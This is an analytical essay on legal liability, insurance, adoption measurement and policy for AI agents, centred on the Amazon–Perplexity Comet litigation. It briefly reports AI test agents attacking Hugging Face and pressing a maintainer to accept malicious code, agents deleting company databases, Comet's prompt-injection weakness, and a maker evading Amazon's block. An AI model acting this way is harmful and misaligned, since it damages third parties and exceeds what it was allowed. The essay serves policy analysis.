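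The order never took effect. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, paused it within days. The court overturned it on 4 August. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) describes the judges' analysis of the technology. The agent takes screenshots of the customer's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for the next step. Only the customer's browser exchanges data with Amazon. The judges concluded that the customer, with the agent's help, accesses Amazon's servers and that Perplexity does not.

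The judges also held that the agent can't be the one that gains access, because the law applies to "whoever" does so, which means a person or a company. They wrote that however advanced the agent is, "it is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". US courts read ambiguous criminal laws in the defendant's favour, and the judges worried that Amazon's reading could make criminals of ordinary customers.

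Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, calling Comet's agent "uniquely reckless" (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). On 10 September the court left the ruling in place. Eleven days later Amazon filed an amended complaint, which relies on contract law instead of hacking law (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). So far the courts have ruled only on the temporary ban.

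The amended complaint also accuses Perplexity of making a statement to the appeals court that was inconsistent with evidence from its own servers. The August ruling depended on the finding that those servers never contact Amazon directly. If that finding is wrong, the hacking claim could be revived.

### Whose permission counts

Amazon's original argument had four steps:

1. Amazon runs the servers, so it decides who may use them.
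2. A customer may use her account, but she can't let in another company that Amazon has told to stay out.
3. Perplexity uses the account through its agent, because its servers choose what the agent does next.
4. Amazon told Perplexity to stop and blocked it, and Perplexity went round the block.

The second step comes from *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 case in which the Ninth Circuit held a company liable for continuing to use Facebook members' accounts after Facebook had told it to stop, even though the members had consented. In August the judges rejected Amazon's third step but not the second. As the law firm ZwillGen points out, they didn't decide whether Perplexity had acted without authorization. *Power Ventures* is therefore still the nearest precedent on the original question of whether the customer's permission or the site's refusal counts, and it favours the site.

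Perplexity's argument was shorter:

1. A customer is entitled to log in to her own account and buy things.
2. She may choose the software she does it with, as she chooses her browser.
3. The agent acts on her instructions and from her computer, so the access is hers.

The judges accepted the third step. The second is the weakest, because customers agree to Amazon's conditions of use when they open an account, and those conditions restrict the software. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) explains that the conditions require agents to identify themselves and keep to the public parts of the site.

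Amazon gives good reasons for wanting agents to identify themselves. Comet was known to be vulnerable to prompt injection, and Amazon can't watch for hijacked agents if it can't tell which visitors are agents. Amazon's advertisers pay only for ads that people see, so it has to filter out automated visits before billing. Kaba's complaint that the agent may not pick the best price is less persuasive, since customers can judge that for themselves.

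But Perplexity had little to gain from identifying its agent, as Amazon demanded, because Amazon's own terms would still have barred the agent from logging in, and so from buying anything.

Perplexity says Amazon's real motive is advertising, which brought Amazon $17.7 billion in the third quarter of 2025. An agent told to find a toaster under $100 ignores sponsored products and suggestions for further purchases. McCarthy, in *When Can Amazon Block an Agentic AI Service?*, notes that search engines and price-comparison tools also threatened established companies by changing what customers see. He argues that if a site can use a criminal law to exclude any such tool, the law protects the site's business as well as its computers. In weighing the public interest, the appeals judges similarly found that a ban would reduce consumer choice.

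Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which need a restaurant's consent to sell its meals. The comparison fits Perplexity's 2024 service, which placed orders from Perplexity's own accounts. It fits Comet less well, because Comet uses the customer's own account, and a customer who sends an assistant to a shop with her loyalty card doesn't usually need the shop's consent.

McCarthy wants courts to separate malicious automation from software that is "disclosed" and directed by the user. Comet was directed by its users but not disclosed. A sensible rule would require agents to identify themselves and limit a dominant retailer's freedom to refuse those that do. Judges can't create that rule under the CFAA, which only covers access, so legislators or competition authorities would have to.

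The August ruling also gives companies a reason to run agents on users' own devices. *Tool or Intruder?* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, warns that courts might decide differently if an agent contacted a site directly instead of through the user's device. A company could therefore be liable under the CFAA for a purchase its agent made from the cloud, even though the same purchase probably wouldn't break that law if the agent ran on the user's laptop. But a hijacked agent can do the most damage on the laptop, because the user is already logged in to everything there.

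### Contracts and blocks in place of hacking law

A site that loses under the CFAA can still win a claim that its user agreement was broken. Ropes & Gray cites the case of hiQ, a company that collected data from LinkedIn's public pages. The Ninth Circuit sided with hiQ on the CFAA claim, but a lower court later found that it had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. The case ended in 2022 with a $500,000 judgment and a permanent ban against hiQ.

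Amazon's position is harder, because its conditions of use bind its customers. To use them against Perplexity, Amazon has to show either that Perplexity also accepted them, as it may have done for the accounts it managed in 2024, or that Perplexity wrongly led customers to break them. Wilson Sonsini lists the second theory, tortious interference, among those the appeals court left open.

Sites can also block agents without going to court. On 20 September Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's new assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. Customers who sent Muse to shop there saw a notice that an unauthorised agent had broken Amazon's terms. Amazon says Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' logins, while Meta says Muse can't see passwords. An agent's maker may find a way past such a block, as Perplexity did within a day of Amazon's block in 2025.

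The ruling spared customers the threat of prosecution but made them legally responsible for the access. The judges added in a footnote that Amazon may still regulate its users through its terms of service. In *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026), law professor Eric Goldman worries that people will take on legal risks without realising it if they have to check every site's terms before sending an agent there. In practice, a shop is more likely to close a customer's account than to sue her.

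### An agent that orders 100 lamps instead of ten

Suppose Sofia, who runs a small guesthouse, asks her agent to order ten lamps at €30 each. It orders 100, the shop sends them, and she owes €3,000 instead of €300. No site has objected to the agent, and nobody has attacked it.

Whether Sofia has to pay the shop depends first on **contract law**. Courts generally ask what the other side could reasonably understand. The order came from Sofia's account with her payment details, so she is probably bound unless the shop knew or should have known that the number was a mistake. An order for 10,000 lamps might suggest a mistake, but 100 is an ordinary number for a business.

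American law is fairly clear that software can make a contract even if no person looked at the transaction. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, allows this. It also lets a person undo a mistake she made while dealing with someone else's automated system, if the system gave her no chance to correct it. This wouldn't help Sofia, because her own agent made the mistake.

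If she had bought the lamps for her home, EU consumer law would normally let her cancel the online purchase within 14 days and get her money back. Businesses don't have that right, though it would help her more than any theory of liability.

The law of agency, which covers people who act for others, leads to a similar result. Sofia authorised a purchase of ten. If a human assistant ordered 100, the order might still bind her if her own conduct had led the shop to believe that the assistant could place such orders. But she could then recover the loss from the assistant, who had disobeyed her. An AI agent has no money and can't be sued. If courts apply the same rule to software, users could be bound by orders they didn't authorise, with no way to recover the loss from the agent.

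Sofia would therefore have to turn to the company that makes the agent. Its terms will probably limit what it owes her. Kaba notes, for example, that Perplexity's terms disclaim responsibility for the security of the data it collects. Courts can strike down unfair terms, more readily for consumers than for businesses, but Sofia would have to sue for her €2,700.

To win in negligence, she would have to prove that the maker failed to take reasonable care and that this caused her loss. The maker would be in a weak position if it knew that its agent misread quantities and still let the agent place unusually large orders without asking her to confirm them. Because the same request may produce the right number the next time, she would need the agent's logs to show what happened. If she had turned off a confirmation step, a court could reduce her compensation or refuse it. Many legal systems, including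 those of England and most US states, also restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses.

One exception produced the best-known ruling on a company's chatbot. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could buy a ticket and claim the bereavement discount afterwards. The airline's policy didn't allow this. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation (a careless false statement that someone reasonably relies on) and ordered it to pay about C$812. The tribunal understood Air Canada to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission".

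The decision doesn't bind other courts, but its reasoning is hard to fault. It concerns a company's own bot, however, and a customer who had no control over it. Sofia chose her agent and gave it her account, so the same reasoning would make her answer to the shop. The cause of the mistake can change the result:

| What happened | Who probably bears the loss | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Sofia's agent misread the number | Sofia | The shop could rely on the order; the maker's terms limit her claim |
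| The shop's own bot turned an order for ten into 100 | The shop | It answers for its own system, as Air Canada did |
| The shop planted text that made her agent order more | The shop, if she can prove it | She can cancel a contract obtained by fraud |
| A stranger planted the text on another site | Sofia | The shop is innocent, and she may never find the stranger |

### What the EU's new product rules cover

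Under product liability, a victim has to show that a product was defective and that the defect harmed her, but not that anyone was careless. The EU's new Product Liability Directive extends this rule to software, including AI, for products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence, and they can presume a defect where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

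None of this would help Sofia, because the directive covers only individuals, and only for death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, not for money spent on unwanted lamps. If an agent deleted someone's family photographs, that person could claim. But the directive excludes data used for professional purposes, so it wouldn't cover a loss like Lemkin's or PocketOS's. It also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, though a company that built such software into a paid product would still be liable.

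In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, to make negligence claims involving AI easier to prove. It withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. The directive would have given only limited help to people harmed by shopping agents. Its duty to disclose evidence applied only to high-risk systems, and for other systems courts would have presumed a causal link only where proving one was excessively difficult. Victims would still have had to show that somebody was at fault.

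### Claims from the summer's attacks

The organisations attacked by test agents in the summer of 2026 had no contract with the laboratories, so no terms of use limit their claims. A claim by Hugging Face against OpenAI under the CFAA would avoid the obstacle that defeated Amazon, because OpenAI ran the agents itself and no customer could count as the person gaining access. But the Act requires intentional access, and nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Judges who regard an agent as a tool would have trouble finding that intention in the agent itself.

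A negligence claim looks more promising. OpenAI's staff let the test continue after the June alarm, which is strong evidence that the company could have prevented the harm. Hugging Face also had costs that a court can measure, such as investigating the break-in and replacing credentials. In Anthropic's cases, a court might have to divide the blame for the open internet connection between Anthropic and Irregular, the testing company.

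AISI's test agent pressed an open-source maintainer to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused, so the attack only took up time and caused worry, which leaves much less to sue for. Lawsuits do little to deter carelessness when an attack harms many people slightly or fails by luck.

### Insurers' exclusions and new cover

Businesses usually insure themselves against such claims, but some insurers have begun to exclude AI. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, wrote optional exclusions for generative AI that insurers could add to general liability policies from January 2026. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude AI risks. AIG said it had no plans at that point to use its exclusions.

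Insurers can cope with one large loss more easily than with thousands of small ones on the same day. Many companies' agents run on the same few models, so one faulty update could cause thousands of small losses at once.

Specialist cover has appeared alongside the exclusions. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company, began offering policies backed by Lloyd's of London insurers that pay when an AI product performs worse than promised. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, founded to insure agents, has them audited against its own security standard before it covers them. If an insurer charges more for an agent with unlimited spending power, the agent's owner has a reason to set a limit. But insurers need records of past losses to set fair prices, and few exist for agents.

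### Whether courts can settle it case by case

The Comet case offers some support for relying on existing law. In March, McCarthy expected courts to take some time to accept that people may delegate ordinary tasks to software. The appeals court largely accepted this five months later, nine months after Amazon sued. The judges relied on an old distinction between a person and a tool and didn't need a theory of machine intent. A statute written for the agents of 2025 might already fit badly, whereas the judges' cautious ruling leaves open how the law should treat agents that act more independently than Comet.

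Those nine months answered a question about the word "access" in one law, for one product design. Two well-funded companies had reason to fight over it, but Sofia has no reason to go to court because a lawyer would soon cost more than her lamps. Small claims rarely reach the courts that set precedents, so the questions that matter most to users may take the longest to settle.

More certainty would not necessarily help her, though, because the rule that binds her to the shop is already reasonably clear, and it is fair to the shop. Her difficulty is passing the loss on to the agent's maker, which is better placed to prevent the mistake, for instance by making the agent ask before an unusually large order. Courts can move some of that loss to the maker case by case, but they tend to uphold the terms that a business customer accepted.

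Another approach would be to adapt the rules for credit cards. US law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised credit card charges to $50, whatever the bank's terms say, which gives banks a strong reason to detect fraud. That limit probably doesn't cover an agent's mistaken order, because the cardholder had authorised the agent to buy. Legislators could set a similar limit for purchases that clearly exceed a user's recorded instructions, with the agent's maker paying the rest. Users would then need a reliable record of their instructions, and makers would need protection from customers who had changed their minds.

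## Whether adoption outpaces institutions: the measurements and the argument

Legislators could adopt a limit like the one for credit cards, but agents might shop quite differently by the time it took effect. This worry is an instance of the pacing problem. Applied to AI agents, the argument has three premises:

1. Agents spread quickly.
2. Law, standards and security practice change slowly.
3. The gap causes harm that faster institutions would prevent.

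People who accept all three claims usually want institutions to speed up or agents to slow down. But someone can agree that agents spread quickly and institutions change slowly, and still doubt that the gap causes the damage.

The idea predates AI agents by decades. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma. While a technology is new, people can easily change it but can't foresee its effects. Once the effects are obvious, so many people depend on it that changing it is slow and expensive. He cited a British royal commission that, in the early days of the motor car, thought the most serious problem was dust from untarred roads. Acting faster wouldn't have helped, because the commission would have regulated dust instead of the car's more serious effects. Collingridge recommended choices whose mistakes people can notice early and reverse cheaply.

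In 2011 Gary Marchant, Braden Allenby and Joseph Herkert published *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*, a collection of essays on what its subtitle calls the pacing problem. Marchant blamed both laws that assume technology stands still and legislatures, agencies and courts that had become slower to act. Faster institutions can fix delay, which was his main concern, but not ignorance, which was Collingridge's.

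### What the adoption surveys count

Most surveys count AI of every kind. The US Census Bureau asks businesses every two weeks whether they have recently used it, and *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives the latest figure. Gallup asks employees about their own use, most recently in the survey behind Kemp's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026). Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries for *Firm Data on AI* (2026). Allen's Federal Reserve note, *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026), compares three American surveys, one of which weights firms by number of employees. Software vendors also run polls. EconoTimes' *Computer-Based U.S. Workers Report Higher Work Demands After AI Use* covers one from Hubstaff, which sells time-tracking software.

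| Survey | What it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, autumn 2026 (Lichtenberg) | US businesses that use AI | 25% |
| Gallup, third quarter of 2026 (Kemp) | US employees who use AI at work at least a few times a year | 53% |
| Gallup, same survey (Kemp) | US employees who use it daily | 16% |
| Yotzov and colleagues, early 2026 | Firms that use AI, according to their executives | 69% |
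| Survey of Business Uncertainty, November 2025 (Allen) | US workers whose employer uses AI | 78% |
| Hubstaff, October 2026 (EconoTimes) | Full-time US workers in computer-based jobs who use AI for work | 79% |

Adoption figures differ mostly because surveys count different things. Suppose a hypothetical town has 100 workers and ten employers, made up of nine shops with two workers each and one factory with 82. Only the factory uses AI, and only 20 of its workers use it themselves. Surveys of this town could correctly report that 10% of employers use AI, that 82% of workers have an employer that uses it, or that 20% of workers use it themselves.

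The American economy looks somewhat like this town. Firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of all firms but employ 56% of workers, according to Allen, and they also use AI the most. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, Willison (2026) averaged six Census surveys up to early October and found that 41% of these large firms used AI, compared with 21% to 24% of firms with fewer than 50 employees.

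Survey wording also affects measured adoption. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked whether a business used AI in "producing goods or services", and about 12% of large firms said yes. It then asked about use in "any of its business functions", and by February the figure was around 30%. If a chart joined the two series, most of the increase would come from the change of question. Since 19 October the Bureau has asked about "Super Intelligence or SI", explaining that this used to be called AI. The 25% figure probably reflects that wording, though it fits the trend from before the change.

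Adoption figures can also depend on who answers the survey. Allen notes that about a tenth of Census respondents don't know whether their firm uses AI, while senior executives may feel pressure to report that it does. Hubstaff's poll left out everyone who doesn't work at a computer, which would have raised its figure regardless of who paid for the poll and probably explains much of the gap between its figure and Gallup's lower one.

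It is easier to establish that adoption is growing than how high it is. The Census figure has risen by roughly two-fifths in a year, from about 18% at the end of 2025. Gallup's share of daily users has doubled since mid-2025, when it was 8%. Businesses have also begun to adopt AI faster than they expected. In 2023 they expected the share using AI to grow by over a quarter within six months, but it grew by 14%, according to a US Bureau of Economic Analysis paper that TechInformed summarises. The latest Census figure, by contrast, is 2.3 points higher than businesses had predicted six months before.

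Most of this use is still shallow. The executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten saw no effect on their firm's employment or productivity over the previous three years. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports on a more detailed Census Bureau survey last winter, which drew about 117,000 responses. Among firms that used AI, 57% used it in three or fewer business functions, and 66% used it only to help people with tasks, not to replace or create any. Only about a tenth of the businesses replied, so despite the large sample, the results could mislead if those businesses differ from the rest.

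### Counting agents

These surveys provide little information about agents. The Census Bureau has long listed "virtual agents" among its examples of AI, so a shop with a customer service chatbot gives the same answer as a company whose agents change its live systems.

Surveys about agents give very different results depending on the stage of adoption they measure. In mid-2025 the consultancy McKinsey found that 62% of respondents' organisations were at least experimenting with agents. A survey of chief information officers by the research firm Gartner found that 17% of organisations had deployed them, according to the marketing blog Digital Applied (2026). The lowest figures count organisations that are scaling agents up in a single function. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* gives 8% for marketing and sales, 7% for human resources, and 5% for each of the three lowest-ranked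 functions.

These numbers are compatible. Suppose 7% of organisations were scaling agents in each of ten functions. The share scaling agents in at least one function could then be anywhere from 7%, if the same organisations were doing so in every function, to 70%, if each was doing so in only one. Single-digit figures for each function therefore don't show that agents are rare overall, but they suggest that few organisations are scaling them across many functions.

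A deployed agent may need a person to approve its actions, and none of these surveys separates supervised agents from unsupervised ones. The closest evidence comes from the records of companies that make agents. Anthropic, for example, reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks off. That figure covers only one product, whose users are mostly developers.

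The share of code changes that agents make would be a better measure of their work, but outsiders can't calculate it reliably. A developer who submits an agent's work under her own name may leave no sign of the agent. Even when a change credits an agent, outsiders can't tell from the credit how much the agent wrote or whether anybody checked it. Indirect evidence suggests that coding agents have changed what companies do. In the survey that IDM describes, 32% of organisations had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because they could build it themselves with coding agents.

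The claim that agents spread quickly therefore holds best for coding and personal agents, which one person can install without asking anybody. OpenClaw gained hundreds of thousands of users within weeks, and downloads of the kits for connecting agents through MCP quadrupled in about seven months. In most other office work, organisations are still trying agents out.

### What makers disclose about safety

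The pace of change in security practice is harder to measure, so researchers have mostly recorded its state at one moment. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), Staufer, Feng and colleagues collected information that was public by the end of 2025 on 30 prominent agents, including Claude Code, Comet and business tools such as Microsoft's Copilot Studio. They looked for eight kinds of safety information on each agent, including its sandboxing and any outside testing. Of the resulting 240 entries, 135 were empty.

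The developers of 25 agents disclosed no results from internal safety tests, and Staufer and colleagues found no information about third-party testing for 23 agents. They list four agents with their own system card, a safety report on the agent and not only on the model inside it: ChatGPT Agent, Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. A case study in the same paper counts only two. A report on the model alone is incomplete because an agent's safety also depends on its tools, memory and permissions.

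The Index is much better evidence that outsiders can't check these agents than that the agents are unsafe, because missing information doesn't prove that a safeguard is missing. Staufer and colleagues used only public material and didn't test the agents. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, and fewer than a quarter responded. Business tools had the most gaps, with 66% of their safety entries empty, but companies that buy these tools may see confidential documents that researchers can't.

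Some gaps matter regardless of what the companies know privately. Four agents that can act on their own had no documented way for a user to stop them. For 21 agents, Staufer and colleagues found no sign that the agent tells people by default that it is an AI. Without that disclosure, it is harder for a website or a stranger to respond appropriately.

### Scores for a hundred agents

Researchers behind the AI Risk Quadrant, published in June 2026, tried to judge the defences themselves. Neelou, Malenkovich and Polyakov (2026), in *AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security*, scored 100 agents on how many ways an attacker could get in, how much damage a hijacked agent could do, and how well its defences would limit that damage. They then sorted the agents by exposure and defences, treating wide exposure as a sign of broad capability:

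| | Strong defences | Weak defences |
|---|---|---|
| **Broad capability, wide exposure** | 11 | 40 |
| **Narrow capability, little exposure** | 33 | 16 |

Help Net Security's headline, *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar*, makes the result sound worse than it is, because 44 of the 100 agents have strong defences. The more worrying finding is that only 22% of the broad agents, which can do the most harm, have strong defences, compared with about two-thirds of the narrow agents. Coding agents and agents that operate a computer scored worst.

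The report appears on the website of Adversa AI, a company that sells AI security and gains if buyers worry about agents. Help Net Security nevertheless calls the report independent. Neelou and colleagues publish their scoring rules, so others can check them, but the choice of weights is a matter of judgment. Their estimate that a sandbox cuts the remaining risk by a factor of 2.6 describes a change in their own scores, not a measured fall in successful attacks.

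They also found no public evidence for 83% of the defences they credited to agents. This agrees with the Index, but both teams relied on public documents, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

Neither project can show that security practice is slow to change, because that requires comparable measurements from two dates. Staufer and colleagues also found poor safety disclosure in their 2024 edition, but they chose the agents differently for that edition. Help Net Security describes the Quadrant as a quarterly snapshot, so later editions could show a trend.

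Neelou told Help Net Security that coding and computer agents "usually bypass procurement gates", because employees sign up for them without going through the purchasing department. A company may therefore have good rules for buying software but not apply them to its riskiest agents, and writing better rules faster wouldn't solve that problem.

The claim that public institutions are slow is roughly right for legislation but less so for non-binding guidance. US agencies published guidance on runaway agents within months of the Hugging Face attack, while the EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems.

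### Whether organisations slow the spread

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are the best-known defenders of the view that AI's effects arrive slowly. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) compares AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society but took time to spread. Factories had electric motors for decades before benefiting much, because owners first had to rearrange the buildings and the work. On this view, organisations won't hand important work to agents until they have learned how to supervise them, so institutions have more time to adapt than AI companies' forecasts suggest.

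Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) restate the position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which also announces a new research organisation. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but think human and organisational change will set the pace of AI's effects. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks whose results are easy to verify and on open-ended ones. This gap would help explain why agents have spread fastest in programming, where tests can catch many mistakes.

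The shallow use reported in the business surveys supports the argument that organizations adopt agents slowly. A bank that wants agents to approve loans, for example, has to change its procedures, train its staff and satisfy its regulators, and each step takes time.

But an agent can cause harm before an organisation has reorganised to use it. The PocketOS incident involved only one developer and one stray token. An agent that adds almost nothing to a company's productivity may still be able to delete the company's database. The delay that Kapoor and colleagues describe therefore protects people less where an employee can install an agent alone than where somebody has to approve it first.

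Their position also gives opponents of regulation less support than they might hope for, because Kapoor and colleagues think institutions "need serious reforms". They call resilience, the ability to absorb harm and recover, the most neglected defence against AI's risks. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the original essay, objects that superintelligent AI would bring changes on a different scale. That could well be true, but it would not mean that businesses are adopting AI any faster today.

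### Whether faster institutions would have prevented the harm

A rule prevents an incident only if it exists in time, people follow it, and following it stops the harm. The pacing argument is mostly about timing, but many recent failures would have happened even if the rules had come early.

Much of the damage occurred because people neglected well-known practices, such as limiting access tokens and revoking old credentials. If people ignore well-known advice, publishing new advice sooner will achieve little.

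This reply is right about what was known but leaves out who had a reason to act. Railway had introduced safeguards that didn't yet cover the PocketOS agent's request, and GitHub had introduced safeguards that didn't yet cover older projects like Nx. In both cases, others stood to lose more than the company that could most easily have made the safe choice standard. Liability or a binding duty can give that company a stronger reason to act. The gap that matters here is between knowledge and practice, and institutions can close it even if they never catch up with the technology.

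Another reply is that existing law already covers agents, as the Air Canada and Comet rulings suggest. But such law is mostly enforced after harm has occurred, and it gives buyers no way to find out beforehand whether anyone has tested an agent.

Early rules can also be wrong, as Collingridge's dilemma predicts. For example, the high-risk list in the EU's AI Act leaves out coding agents. Its drafters concentrated on unfair decisions about people, a real problem and the most visible one at the time. If they had finished two years earlier, the law would probably have fitted agents even less well. This is a good reason to make rules easy to revise, but not to delay them until regulators are certain, because by then companies will have built their products around whatever they were free to do.

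Adoption figures alone can't settle the dispute because they don't measure the rate of harm. If agents did four times as much work in a year and caused twice as many losses, total harm would double while the risk per task would halve. One observer could conclude that institutions were falling behind, and another that practice was improving. Deciding between them would require records of incidents and of how much work agents did. Companies hold most of that information, and most publish little of it.

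### What would narrow the gap, and at what price

Staged access is among the less burdensome proposals. A company releases an agent to a small group, studies what goes wrong, and widens access as the results improve. Anthropic did this with Claude in Chrome. Staged access disadvantages people who have to wait and competitors of the firms that get access first. It also depends on a company controlling who can use the agent, so it would do little for open-source software like OpenClaw.

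Customers can instead give an agent permissions in stages, whatever its maker does. Neelou and colleagues advise companies to "launch narrow, prove controls in production, then expand deliberately". An office agent might start by reading records, then make changes that a person can undo, and only later do anything irreversible. This is somewhat less convenient, but it would have protected Lemkin's database on Replit. The customer has to know enough to set the limits, and many users don't.

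Independent investigation of incidents could stop other companies from repeating a mistake, though it would not prevent the first one. A small permanent body might need only a few dozen specialists. The larger burden would fall on the companies, which would have to preserve records and open them to outsiders. An official investigator could set its own scope, unlike the outside reviewers of the Hugging Face attack. Companies would fear that speaking openly might help people sue them. American aviation law addresses this by keeping accident investigators' reports out of lawsuits for damages, and a similar rule could work here.

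Duties triggered by capability would change more. The EU's and California's thresholds for training computation don't account for the tools and permissions that turn a model into an agent. A law could instead apply to any agent that can run commands, spend money or delete data. Makers of such agents would have to provide a sandbox, a usable log and, where possible, a way to undo the agent's actions. These are established controls, so legislators would be less likely to require the wrong thing. Such a law would cover the PocketOS agent. It would burden small developers the most, because even a simple script can delete files, so the law would need to exempt hobby projects. An exemption broad enough to spare them might also cover a future project like OpenClaw.

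Slower release would have the largest drawbacks. Users would wait longer for better agents, including defenders who use them to repair software. A company that slowed down alone could lose customers to one that didn't, so the proposal would probably need an agreement or a law covering all the main developers. Slower release also wouldn't have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, because most of the agents involved ran on an unreleased model. To prevent attacks of that kind, companies would have to slow their internal use and testing as well.

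Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change "can buy valuable time", but they object to preserving the status quo for its own sake. A delay helps only if someone uses the time. The EU's postponement of its high-risk rules, for instance, will achieve little if the technical standards are still late. A delay makes more sense when it ends once a condition is met, such as a company showing outside testers that its sandbox holds and that staff will stop a test when an alarm sounds. A company that could already meet that condition would barely be delayed.
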